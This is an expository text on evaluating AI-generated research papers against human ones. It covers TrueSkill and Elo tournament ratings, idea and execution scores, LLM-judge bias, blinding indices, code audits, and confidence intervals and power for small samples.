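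Elo systems usually adjust ratings after each contest, so the same results in a different order can produce different ratings. *Ranking Unraveled* (2025) identifies inconsistent rankings as a problem with using Elo to compare language models. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once, so their order doesn't affect the ratings. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the package behind a public leaderboard of language models, also calculates confidence intervals for such rankings.

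APE reports Elo ratings but ranks its papers with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed. TrueSkill gives each paper a mean, *μ*, which is the best estimate of its strength, and an uncertainty, *σ*, which shrinks as the paper takes part in more contests. Ignoring draws, its formula is

P(A beats B) = Φ((*μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>) / √(2*β*² + *σ*<sub>A</sub>² + *σ*<sub>B</sub>²))

Here *β* is how much a paper's performance varies from one contest to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. With TrueSkill's standard settings, a paper with a 5-point lead has about an 80% chance of winning if both papers have a *σ* of 1. If both ratings are as uncertain as those of new papers, the chance is only 65%.

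APE orders its papers by *μ* − 3*σ*, a cautious estimate. A paper with a *μ* of 27 and a *σ* of 4 scores 15, so it ranks below one with a *μ* of 25 and a *σ* of 2, which scores 19. This stops a paper from reaching the top after a couple of lucky wins, but it also penalises papers that have had few contests.

In April 2026, Zampa found average cautious scores of 27.8 for human papers and 12.3 for machine papers. The dataset had only 41 human papers and 981 machine papers, so each human paper had probably taken part in many more contests. Raising *σ* from 1 to 3 lowers a paper's score by 6 points, so some of the gap may reflect uncertainty about the machine papers rather than their quality.

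### From 3.5% to about 17%

| Date (2026) | Machine papers | Judge | Machine win rate | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | about 264 | Gemini 3 Flash | 3.5% | 576 |
| April | 912 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | up to 17% | 274 |

The April figure comes from *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Ning Li, 2026), which reports that human papers won 82.9% of contests. Machine papers won 17.1% if there were no draws, and less if the project counts a draw when the judge picks a different winner after the order is swapped.

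The machine papers may well have improved, but the judge also changed, and that alone could have raised the win rate. The win rate would also rise, even with the same papers and judge, if the project began matching human papers with its higher-rated machine papers. Having the newer judge repeat the February contests would separate these explanations.

The Elo ratings seem to give a different result. In Zampa's data, the human papers averaged 1743 and the machine papers 1263. If every paper had exactly its group's average rating, this 480-point gap would mean that machine papers won only 6% of their contests with human papers.

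Much of the difference could come from the spread of ratings within each group. Suppose one machine paper is 80 points below its human opponent and another is 880 points below. The average gap is 480 points, but the first paper wins 39% of the time and the second less than 1%, so together they win about 20% of their contests. A few strong papers can account for most of a group's wins. Converting a win rate into an Elo gap, as in the table, is therefore exact only if all the papers in each group are equally strong.

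### Weak ideas or weak execution?

A win rate doesn't show why the machine papers lose. Li scored the ideas and their execution separately for 912 machine papers and 41 of the human ones.

To score the ideas, Li had a language model summarise each paper's abstract and introduction in 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models then sorted the summaries into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". Both had been trained on past publications, with journal prestige as the measure of an idea's quality. A paper's idea score is the average probability the two models gave to the top tier. To score the execution, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the full paper and marked it from 1 to 5 on six dimensions.

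| Measure | Human papers | Machine papers | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea score | 47.1% | 16.5% | 2.23 |
| Execution, overall | 4.38 | 3.84 | 0.90 |
| Explaining why an effect occurs, and where else it holds | 4.20 | 3.32 | 1.43 |
| Data quality | 4.85 | 4.03 | 1.05 |
| Credibility of the research design | 4.41 | 3.69 | 0.81 |
| Statistical methods | 4.24 | 3.71 | 0.74 |
| Writing | 4.88 | 4.58 | 0.55 |
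| Robustness checks | 3.98 | 3.91 | 0.08 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups. A *d* of 2.23 is very large. If both sets of scores followed normal curves with the same spread, a random human paper would have a better idea score than a random AI paper about 94% of the time. But the rank test that Li reports implies about 85%, so the groups overlap more than normal curves with this *d* would.

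Li concludes that ideas account for 71% of the quality gap. This figure is the idea gap (2.23 standard deviations) divided by the sum of the idea and execution gaps (2.23 + 0.90), which assumes that a standard deviation of idea quality matters as much to a paper as one of execution. The tournament results suggest that execution matters more, because execution scores had a correlation of 0.40 with a paper's rank and idea scores only 0.22. Weighting the two gaps by those correlations reduces the share due to ideas to roughly 57%.

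The idea scores are also circular, because the models learned to recognise ideas from prestigious journals and every human paper came from one. The levels of the scores are doubtful too. One model put 73% of the human papers in the tier meant for the top five journals, though only nine of the original 43 had appeared in one of those journals. The same model put 23% of the machine papers in that tier, while the other model gave them an average top-tier probability of 2%. Li also notes that the models learned mainly from management research, not economics.

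Seven of the 912 machine papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. If the two qualities are nearly unrelated, as Li finds, about a quarter of human papers would do the same. By these measures, only a few machine papers are as good as a typical article in these journals.

Some of the machine papers' weakness comes from the project's rules. APE uses only data that a program can download, while human economists can negotiate access to government records. APE's choice of methods is also narrow. Li found that 74% of machine papers and 24% of human ones used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that didn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *AI One-Shot Papers* reported an earlier count of 592 APE papers and put the share at 64%, including a closely related method. He worries that difference-in-differences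 looks mechanical but takes careful judgement to do well.

Li's result need not contradict Si and colleagues' finding on novelty, because Li's human ideas came from published articles rather than quick proposals. FARS's reviewers gave low marks for contribution, which fits Li's result better.

### Crowded topics

Zampa tested whether machine papers do better on subjects that economists have already studied heavily. The test used 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. A program converted each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored each APE paper on how closely it resembled its 100 nearest neighbours, so a high score means a crowded topic.

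Among machine papers, one standard deviation more crowding was associated with an Elo rating 45 points higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). This is a modest difference, equivalent to a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%. Among human papers, the difference was 11 points (interval −34 to 56).

Zampa suggests that the agents write better papers when they can follow established examples, which is plausible. The judge might also find familiar topics more convincing. Zampa argues that this preference should have helped human papers too, but the interval for human papers includes 45, so they could show the same effect. A direct test of the difference between the groups was significant for the TrueSkill scores but not for Elo.

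### What the contests can and can't measure

Pairwise comparison avoids the main problem with the ICLR scores, because judges don't need to agree on what a 6 means. It doesn't remove favouritism, though. If Gemini is biased towards machine-written prose, the machine papers' true win rate is lower than 17%.

Another possible bias works in the opposite direction. Economists often circulate drafts for years before publication, so Gemini's training data may include some of the human articles, or discussions of them. Gemini could then favour the articles it recognises, even with the authors' names removed.

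The human papers had all passed review at journals that reject most submissions, so the machine papers' 17% win rate against them does not show how machine papers compare with rejected or ordinary work. The tournament includes no typical human working papers, which might win more or less often than the machine papers did. Zampa recommends adding lower-quality, unpublished and rejected papers.

The ratings also don't provide an absolute standard. Adding 500 points to every Elo rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, and if every paper became equally worse, the ratings could stay the same. A paper can also win a contest and still be wrong. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report from *The Economist* that Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner used AI to check 1,000 APE papers. The check found at least one severe error in 842 of them, and some of these errors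 invalidated the main result.

*The Economist* also had the company Refine examine 100 articles accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Refine used several AI models and a human reviewer, and one in ten articles had a grave error. The two checks used different procedures, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that the machine papers probably contain more serious errors.

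Gemini Flash models judged the contests and produced Li's execution scores, and Zampa's results are based on the tournament ratings. If Gemini misses a certain kind of fault, that fault will go undetected in the contests, Li's scores and Zampa's results. Li presents the shared judge as a way to keep the methods consistent, but it also means the execution scores are not an independent check on the tournament.

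Human experts do not appear to have checked the judge's decisions. The project planned to run human evaluations once it had 1,000 papers. It reached that number by April 2026 but seems not to have published any results. Zampa was still calling for such a check in May. *Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems, lists possible bias in the judge as a limitation.

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) found that an older language model could distinguish economics papers of different quality but showed biases. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro's ratings of economics and social-science papers with those of paid experts. Neither study tested how often experts would choose the same winners as Gemini.

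## Designing a blinded rating of machine and human papers

The table compares the seven cases. SAR is the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

| Case | Who rated | Blinded? | Human papers | Same judge for both groups? | Code checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Recruited experts | Yes | 49 commissioned ideas, 19 of them carried out | Yes | Reviewers had it for both groups of projects |
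| The AI Scientist | Workshop reviewers | Yes, but they knew some papers were machine-written | The workshop's other 40 submissions | Yes | Machine papers only, by the system's own team |
| FARS | 55 volunteers; SAR | Not the volunteers | None | No | Machine papers only |
| ResearchArena | SAR; three agents; the researchers | SAR saw only the paper | 100 accepted and 100 rejected at ICLR 2025 | SAR only | Machine papers only |
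| LLM-REVal | Language models; people for 15 pairs | Yes, in the human check | 100 ICLR submissions, 41 of them accepted | Yes | No, the results were invented |
| ICLR 2026 scores | Conference reviewers; language models | Author names hidden | Conference submissions, with no machine group | No machine group | No |
| Project APE | Gemini, in pairwise contests | Yes | 43 journal articles | Yes | Machine papers only |

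Only Si and colleagues had blinded raters score both groups with access to the code. This was possible because people had carried out every project, so the code didn't reveal where the idea came from. For papers that a machine produced from start to finish, no case combines blinded human raters, human papers of every quality level and a code check on both groups. The design below combines all three.

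### Draw the human papers at random

The human papers should be a random sample of everything submitted to one conference, including rejected and withdrawn papers. Project APE used only articles from leading journals, so its results don't show how machine papers compare with ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues included rejected papers but not withdrawn ones, so the quality of the average submission remained uncertain. Of the ICLR 2026 papers that were accepted, rejected or withdrawn, about 28% were accepted, 45% rejected and 27% withdrawn. A sample of 60 in those proportions would have 17 accepted, 27 rejected and 16 withdrawn papers.

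*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) matched topics well but selected the human papers badly. Ten experts gave blinded ratings to five machine papers on detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and to 15 human papers from three conferences. The researchers found the human papers by keyword and gave priority to the most cited. Highly cited papers are better than average, and specialists may recognise them.

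Length should match too, which is easiest if the system gets the conference's page limit before it starts. The human papers should be the versions the conference's reviewers first read, not later revisions.

If an LLM is judging, the papers also need to be newer than its training data, but recent human papers contain a lot of work done by AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* examined the AI-use statements in 160 submissions to ICLR 2027. None reported using no AI, and 24 described AI doing research largely on its own, such as running experiments. The best compromise is probably to report the human average both with and without such papers.

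One weak entry can also distort the average of a small human sample. In Liu and colleagues' study, reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, yet the human and machine plans had almost the same average score. One human plan scored 2.4 out of 5 and pulled the human average down.

### Fix the machine sample in advance

The AI Scientist's team submitted three of 37 write-ups, and Google's average for its machine papers left out 21 failed attempts. To prevent this kind of selection, researchers should register in advance how many papers the system will attempt, on which topics, and how many of them raters will score. If raters can't score them all, they should score a random sample. Researchers should count an attempt that produces no paper as a failure and report the failure rate beside the average score.

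Raters can also score a selection of the system's best papers, as long as those papers form a separate group. In their study of proposals, Si and colleagues kept two such selections separate, one made by Claude and one by Si. Only 17 of Claude's 49 ideas were also in Si's selection.

### Use one form, with a label on every score

Raters should use the form from the conference and year that supplied the human papers, with the wording printed beside each number. The change in ICLR's numbering between 2025 and 2026 was enough to move an average by about 0.7 points.

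Sub-scores help explain the overall rating. When experts rated Si and colleagues' proposals, overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility. In Liu and colleagues' study, LLM judges scored machine plans more than a point higher than human plans for clarity and for planning of data and tools. The gap was only about 0.7 points for whether the methods suited the goal, a difference that an overall average would have hidden.

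### Raters who use the numbers differently

Two raters can agree about a paper and still give it different scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, call this miscalibration. They suppose that each paper has a true value *x* and that reviewer *j* turns it into a score *y*:

*y* = *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*)

The function *f*<sub>*j*</sub> must rise with *x* but can otherwise have any shape. One reviewer might score everything between 0.6 and 1, and another everything between 0 and 0.4.

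The simplest correction assumes that *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) = *x* + *b*<sub>*j*</sub> and subtracts *b*<sub>*j*</sub>, the reviewer's usual generosity. A slightly more general one assumes that *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) = *a*<sub>*j*</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>*j*</sub>, which also allows for reviewers who spread their scores more widely. Wang and Shah object that real miscalibration is usually more complicated, and that a handful of papers per reviewer is too little data to estimate even *b*<sub>*j*</sub>. They quote John Langford, a programme chair of ICML 2012, who tried such corrections and "generally found it significantly harmful".

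Using a few anchor papers to correct for raters' harshness can make scores less accurate. In the NeurIPS 2014 figures, general harshness had a variance of 0.24, and a reviewer's personal opinion of a particular paper had a variance of 1.27. Suppose every rater scores three anchor papers whose ratings are already known, and we subtract the rater's average excess on those papers from their other scores. That average includes personal opinion with a variance of 1.27 / 3 = 0.42, so the correction adds more error variance than the 0.24 it removes.

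With these variances, it takes six anchors before the full correction helps. With three, it is better to subtract only part of the excess:

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42) = 36%

This lowers the variance of the error from 0.24 to about 0.15. The reviewers of Si and colleagues' proposals varied more in harshness, so a correction would become worthwhile sooner with a panel like that one.

Anchors are more useful for checking the panel as a whole. The volunteers who rated the FARS papers gave them an average of 3.23, but nobody knows what they would have given ordinary ICLR submissions. If the human papers come from ICLR, all of them can serve as anchors, and the organisers can compare the panel's average for them with the average from ICLR's own reviewers. ICLR's reviews are public, so raters should agree not to look them up and should say afterwards if they recognised a paper.

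Another approach is to keep only the order in which each reviewer ranks the papers. Miscalibration doesn't change that order, but a reviewer who has read only one paper can't rank anything. Wang and Shah show that the scores are still useful in that case. Suppose reviewer A would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the weaker one 0.7, while reviewer B would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reads one paper, assigned at random.

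| Who reads the better paper | Its score | Score of the weaker paper | Gap | Is the higher-scored paper better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | No |

Choosing the paper with the higher score is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. But the gap is larger when that choice is right. This is true whenever one assignment gives the right answer and the other the wrong one, because each reviewer would score the better paper higher if they read both. Wang and Shah therefore choose the higher-scored paper with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap, for example

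(1 + *w*) / 2, where *w* = gap / (1 + gap)

In this example, their rule picks the better paper 72% of the time under the first assignment and 36% under the second, averaging 54%. The gain is small and depends on assigning the papers at random.

### Assign papers at random, to several raters each

Every rater should score both machine and human papers, drawn at random from topics the rater knows, and every paper should have at least three raters. A harsh rater then won't tend to lower one group's scores more than the other's. FARS's volunteers chose which papers to review, and 14 of the 16 papers with the highest average score had only one reviewer.

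Si and colleagues had four or five reviewers for each finished project. They paid $50 per review, and a review took 52.5 minutes on average. At those rates, three reviews each of 60 machine and 60 human papers would take 315 hours and cost $18,000. The papers in Si and colleagues' study were short, so reviews of full-length papers would take longer.

Each rater should get the papers in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. Raters also shouldn't know how many of the papers are AI-generated. One of Liu and colleagues' reviewers guessed that a plan was AI-written simply because they had "already selected two humans".

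### Hide the origin, then ask raters to guess it

All papers should use the same template, without names, acknowledgements, AI-use statements or links to code. Other clues to whether a person or a machine wrote a paper are harder to remove. Kimi Code's papers in ResearchArena averaged only 0.8 figures, and 85% of their titles consisted of a name, a colon and a subtitle. Liu and colleagues' reviewers suspected a machine when a plan looked "too clean", had round-number timelines or cited nothing. They suspected a person when a plan cited the author's own work or used insider jargon.

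Removing every clue to authorship would damage the papers. LLM-REVal removed figures and references, which may have made the human papers look incomplete, so it is better to keep them. Having a language model rewrite all the texts hides their style better, and after Si and colleagues did this, experts could only guess which were machine-written. But the presentation score then partly measures the rewriting. Rewriting is more attractive when an LLM is the judge, because it gives both groups similar prose.

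Raters should guess whether a paper was written by a machine or a human only after submitting their scores, since someone who has just called a paper machine-written may score it accordingly. Liu and colleagues' human reviewers guessed before scoring. Reversing the order barely changed the LLM judges' scores, but the team didn't test the reversed order with people.

### A blinding index

In some medical trials, researchers ask patients which treatment they think they received, and turn the answers into a blinding index. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, propose one that is easy to adapt to papers:

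*B* = share of machine papers called machine − share of human papers called machine

*B* is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if the guesses are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every guess is wrong. It equals the accuracy on machine papers plus the accuracy on human papers, minus 1.

Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, provide data for an example. They took 15 published urology studies and had three language models each write a new abstract from the text of every study. Eight urologists then judged all 60 abstracts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

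| | Called machine | Called human | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine abstracts | 172 | 177 | 11 |
| Human abstracts | 44 | 73 | 3 |

Leaving out the unsure answers,

*B* = 172/349 − 44/117 = 0.49 − 0.38 = 0.12

The urologists did slightly better than chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.21, but it should be wider because each urologist judged many abstracts.

Hack and colleagues emphasise that reviewers were right about 62% of human abstracts but only 49% of machine ones (p = 0.011). That difference doesn't measure how well reviewers could tell the two apart. Reviewers who called every abstract human without reading it would be right about 100% of the human abstracts and 0% of the machine ones, yet their *B* would be 0.

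An older measure, the Bang index, has the same weakness. It subtracts the share of wrong guesses from the share of right ones, separately for each group. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives 0.2 or 0.3 as rough limits for successful blinding. The urologists' index is −0.01 for machine abstracts and 0.24 for human ones. About half of the 0.24 comes from their tendency to answer "human".

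Petroff and colleagues advise against offering an "unsure" option, because how often people choose it depends on how the question is asked. In their heart trial, 29% of patients chose it at one site and 72% at another. If the option is offered anyway, they split those answers evenly between the two guesses, which gives the urologists a *B* of 0.11.

### How well experts recognise machine texts

The same calculation works for other studies.

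| Study | Texts | Who guessed | Machine texts right | Human texts right | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack and colleagues | Abstracts | 8 urologists | 49% | 62% | 0.12 |
| Liu and colleagues | One-page plans | 4 physicists and astronomers | 79% | 72% | 0.51 |
| Liu and colleagues | The same plans | Claude Opus 4.8; ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Two more studies give similar extremes. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, which gives a *B* of 0.21. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports that an informed reader correctly classified 108 of 120 introductions to research papers, which gives a *B* of 0.80. Half of the introductions came with notes on their structure, which may have helped the reader.

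Short texts about the same study seem hardest to tell apart, and the difficulty depends on which model wrote them. *B* was 0.02 for Claude's urology abstracts and 0.19 for GPT-5.5's. The urologists who felt confident were right no more often than the others, and they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

Whole papers contain many more clues to authorship. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison of machine proposals with human papers, *B* was 0.47. A panel reading whole papers should therefore expect imperfect blinding.

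LLM judges have become much better at recognising machine texts. *Can ChatGPT Recognize Its Own Writing in Scientific Abstracts?* (Sebo, 2025) found that ChatGPT-4.0 misclassified 49% of abstracts in one round and 47.5% in another. A year later, the two models in Liu and colleagues' study classified all 32 plans correctly. The test was small, but it shows that withholding the authorship label may not blind a current LLM judge.

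If *B* is well above 0, comparing the scores of papers that raters guessed correctly and incorrectly won't show how much guessing the origin affected the scores, since a rater may guess that a paper is machine-written because it is bad. A better check is to tell a random group of raters the true origin of each paper. If their scores show the same gap between machine and human papers as the other raters' scores, knowing the origin probably made little difference.

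### What an AI label does to a rating

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* measured how a label affects LLM judges and a related decision model. The study changed only the AI-use statement in 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI.

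Stronger statements did lower the ratings. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review, three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings. Gemini 4 Argon's ratings fell by 0.48 points when it gave only a rating and by 0.32 when it wrote a review first. When the statement said AI had done everything, all six reviewers gave ratings that were 0.22 to 4.12 points lower. The largest drop, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, shrank to 0.51 when the model wrote a review first.

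Even a small penalty can change decisions. The researchers simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer accepted the top 27.4% of papers. For reviewers that applied a significant penalty, adding the agent statement to an accepted paper raised its chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points, beyond the rejections that a second review would cause anyway.

We know of no study that has tested such a statement by itself on human reviewers. The closest evidence, from an experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), is mixed. Researchers edited abstracts, and other people then reviewed them. Telling the editors that AI had written an abstract slightly lowered their confidence that it was acceptable, but the effect was only marginally significant. When editors knew the source, reviewers accepted 77% of the edited AI abstracts and 74% of the human ones, a difference that could easily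 be due to chance.

### Check the code afterwards, for both groups

Reviewers can't stay blinded if they also audit a paper's artifacts, because anyone who reads an AI agent's logs can tell that a machine did the work. FARS's reviewers could see the code and logs while rating the papers, so we can't tell how much the files, rather than the papers themselves, contributed to the low average score.

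The solution is to do the two in sequence. Raters score the papers without any files, and their scores become final. Other people then audit both groups with the same list of questions:

- Does every number in the tables match the saved output?
- Does the code do what the paper describes?
- Do the references exist?

Zhang and colleagues asked questions like these because anyone with the files can settle them, but they audited only machine papers. If AI agents do the checking, they should have read-only access to the files, as in ResearchArena.

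Many human papers have no public code. Authors who release it may be more careful than average, so auditing only their papers could make the human group look too good. The auditors should ask all the authors for their files and report how many supplied them. A paper without files should count as unverified rather than as passing or failing.

The ratings and the audit results should be reported separately. Suppose the machine papers average 4.4 and the human papers 4.2, but the audit finds false results in 40% of the machine papers and 5% of the human ones. A combined score would hide how much less trustworthy the machine papers are, because a dull paper with sound results and an exciting one with fabricated results could both get a 4.

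### Consent, and the cost to conferences

Raters on a recruited panel should know that some of the papers are machine-written. Human authors also need protection, especially if their papers are unpublished. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* didn't name the submissions it used or publish the altered versions, and it used settings that kept the papers out of AI training.

Submitting machine papers to a real conference is harder. ICLR announced during the 2026 review process that it would desk-reject papers with extensive, undisclosed LLM use. It uses detection software only to flag suspicious papers, and an area chair must then find concrete evidence, such as invented references. Secretly submitting machine papers as a test would break the rules and add to the area chairs' work.

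From 2027, every ICLR submission must include an AI-use statement, and an accurate one would end the blinding in an open test if reviewers saw it. The organisers would have to collect the statements but hide them from reviewers. They would also need to agree to the test in advance, as the workshop's organisers did for the AI Scientist, and let reviewers opt out.

Even with permission, the reviewing burden could be large. ICLR 2026 had about 3.9 reviews per submission, so all 166 FARS papers would need roughly 650 reviews. At 52.5 minutes each, that is about 570 hours, more than the 417 hours FARS took to produce the papers. A conference can reasonably review a handful of machine papers, as the workshop did, but a sample large enough to estimate an average should go to a paid panel.

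## Comparing two score distributions, and what small samples can show

Once raters have scored both groups, the simplest comparison is to subtract the average score of the human papers from the average score of the AI-generated papers. A different sample of papers would have given a different gap, so the gap needs a margin of error.

### The margin of error on a gap

The standard error of an average measures how much the average would vary from one random sample of papers to the next. For *n* papers whose scores have a standard deviation of *s*,

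SE = *s* / √*n*

and for the gap between two separate groups,

SE = √(*s*<sub>1</sub>² / *n*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>² / *n*<sub>2</sub>)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every average. Most reports of question-and-answer tests of language models leave it out.

The SAR scores that Zhang and colleagues collected for ResearchArena make a good example. Claude Code's 39 papers averaged 5.45 with a standard deviation of 0.70, and the 100 rejected ICLR papers averaged 5.34 with a standard deviation of 0.75. The gap is 0.11 and its standard error is

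√(0.70² / 39 + 0.75² / 100) = 0.135

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the gap.

| Comparison of SAR scores | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code minus rejected papers | +0.11 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Claude Code minus accepted papers | −0.14 | −0.39 to 0.11 |
| FARS minus rejected papers | −0.28 | −0.47 to −0.09 |
| FARS minus accepted papers | −0.53 | −0.70 to −0.36 |
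| Accepted minus rejected papers | +0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 |

Both of Claude Code's intervals include zero, so its papers could score higher or lower than either human group's papers on SAR. FARS scores below both groups. Claude Code's intervals are probably a little too narrow, because it wrote three papers in each of 13 fields and papers in the same field may get similar scores.

Matching papers by topic, as LLM-REVal did, can narrow the interval. The analyst calculates the gap within each pair and averages those gaps. If the two groups have equal standard deviations and the scores within a pair have a correlation of 0.3, matching reduces the variance of the average gap by 30%, the same reduction as adding about 43% more papers without matching. If the correlation is zero, matching doesn't narrow the interval.

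### From a gap to a chance of winning

A gap of 0.25 points is large if scores hardly vary and small if they vary a lot. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, the chance that a random paper from the first group outscores one from the second is

Φ(gap / √(*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>²))

where Φ again converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. For SAR's scores of accepted and rejected papers, this gives

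Φ(0.25 / √(0.59² + 0.75²)) = Φ(0.26) = 0.60

This is the AUC of 0.60 given earlier for SAR. Statisticians call the same quantity the probability of superiority when the two groups are machine and human papers. A Claude Code paper would outscore a rejected human paper 54% of the time and an accepted one 44% of the time. For a FARS paper, the figures are 39% and 27%.

Scoring more papers makes the estimate of this probability more precise but doesn't tend to move it further from 50%. With a million papers, a gap of 0.11 would be highly statistically significant, but a machine paper would still outscore a human paper only 54% of the time.

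### When the average misleads

Review scores are ordinal, so the verdicts have an order but the distances between them are a matter of convention. If ten machine papers all get "just below the threshold", while four of ten human papers get "reject" and the other six get "just above the threshold", which group has the higher average depends on the numbers assigned to the verdicts.

| Form | Machine average | Human average |
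|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 (reject 3, just below 5, just above 6) | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| ICLR 2026 (reject 2, just below 4, just above 6) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The machine papers have a higher mean score than the human papers on the 2025 form but a lower one on the 2026 form, although no reviewer changed a verdict. The probability of superiority is 60% in favour of the human papers on both forms, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

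*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues for ordinal methods in research on human–computer interaction and describes an almost century-old dispute over whether to treat ratings as measurements. Researchers still disagree about scales that combine many questions, but most agree that answers to a single question, such as an overall rating, need ordinal methods. Applied strictly, this would rule out most of the averages quoted for machine papers. That seems too strict to me, since an average is a useful summary when the two distributions have similar shapes, but it shouldn't be the only one.

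Acceptance also depends on the upper end of the distribution, which can change even when the average doesn't change much. Between 2023 and 2025, the average first-round rating at ICLR fell only slightly, from 4.94 to 4.78. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the share of papers averaging 6 or more fell by over a third in the same period, from 20.7% to 13.3%, while the share averaging 4 or less barely changed.

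In the next example, two groups of 100 papers have the same average on the 2026 scale.

| Score | Machine papers | Human papers | Machine papers at or below this score | Human papers at or below this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 60 | 25 | 80% | 65% |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 85% |
| 8 | 0 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 | | |

The last two columns, when plotted, are the groups' cumulative curves. A lower curve is better, because fewer papers scored that low or lower. The curves cross here because the machine group has fewer papers at 2 or below, but the human group has more at 6 or above. If one group's curve is never above the other's, that group has the higher average under any numbering that keeps the verdicts in order. If the curves cross, as they also do in the example with ten papers, which group does better depends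 on how the verdicts are numbered or where the conference sets its acceptance threshold.

The Mann–Whitney test compares every machine paper with every human paper and counts how often the machine paper scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The resulting share estimates the probability of superiority, and the test checks whether it is further from a half than chance would explain. Neuhäuser and Ruxton (2024), in *A note on the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test and tied observations*, advise keeping the ties and using an exact version of the test. This matters for review scores, since a quarter of the pairs in the example are ties.

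But the test would find almost no difference here, because the machine papers win 39% of the pairs and tie 25%, which gives a probability of superiority of 51.5%. *Longitudinal Extension of the Win Odds for Ordinal Repeated Measurements* points out that a value of one half doesn't mean that two distributions are equal. *Analyzing lognormal data* explains that the test compares medians only if the distributions have the same shape, though people often assume it always does. It also describes a related test, Brunner–Munzel, which gives a confidence interval for the probability of superiority.

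The simplest way to detect the difference is to compare the shares of papers that score at or above the acceptance threshold. In the example, 20% of machine papers and 35% of human papers score 6 or more, a gap of 15 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 3 to 27 points. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the scores, because someone who tries every threshold can usually find one that favours their system.

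SAR gave a 6 or higher to 8 of Claude Code's 39 ResearchArena papers (21%) but to only 1 of 102 FARS papers (1%), although the two groups' averages differ by only 0.39 points. A normal curve with the FARS papers' average and standard deviation would put six or seven of them at 6 or above, so it overstates how many scored that high. The 21% is uncertain because it is based on only 39 papers, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 36%.

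### Three papers or a hundred

Three papers whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 give an average with a 95% margin of

4.30 × 1.5 / √3 = 3.7 points

either way. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three papers also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. As the number of papers grows, the multiplier approaches 1.96.

| Papers | 95% margin for a standard deviation of 1.5 |
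|---|---|
| 3 | ±3.7 |
| 5 | ±1.9 |
| 10 | ±1.1 |
| 30 | ±0.6 |
| 100 | ±0.3 |

The AI Scientist's three workshop papers had an average score of 4.67, with an interval of 0.5 to 8.8. The interval covers most of the scale, so the average is about as uninformative as the system's one-in-three success rate.

Many researchers use a bootstrap instead. They draw new samples from their own papers, allowing repeats, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting averages. For the AI Scientist's three papers this gives 3.00 to 6.33, which is misleadingly narrow. One resample in 27 consists of the lowest-scoring paper three times. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval starts at that paper's score, and it ends at the highest score for the same reason. The system's true average could lie outside these limits. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that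 bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the usual large-sample formula both perform poorly on small tests of language models. It recommends Bayesian intervals or methods designed for small samples.

The same arithmetic shows how many papers a study needs. Power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

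*n* = 7.85 × 2*s*² / *d*²

papers, where *d* is the difference to detect and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. At a standard deviation of 1.3, close to the 1.25 for papers' final averages at ICLR 2025, detecting half a point takes

7.85 × 2 × 1.3² / 0.5² = 106 papers per group

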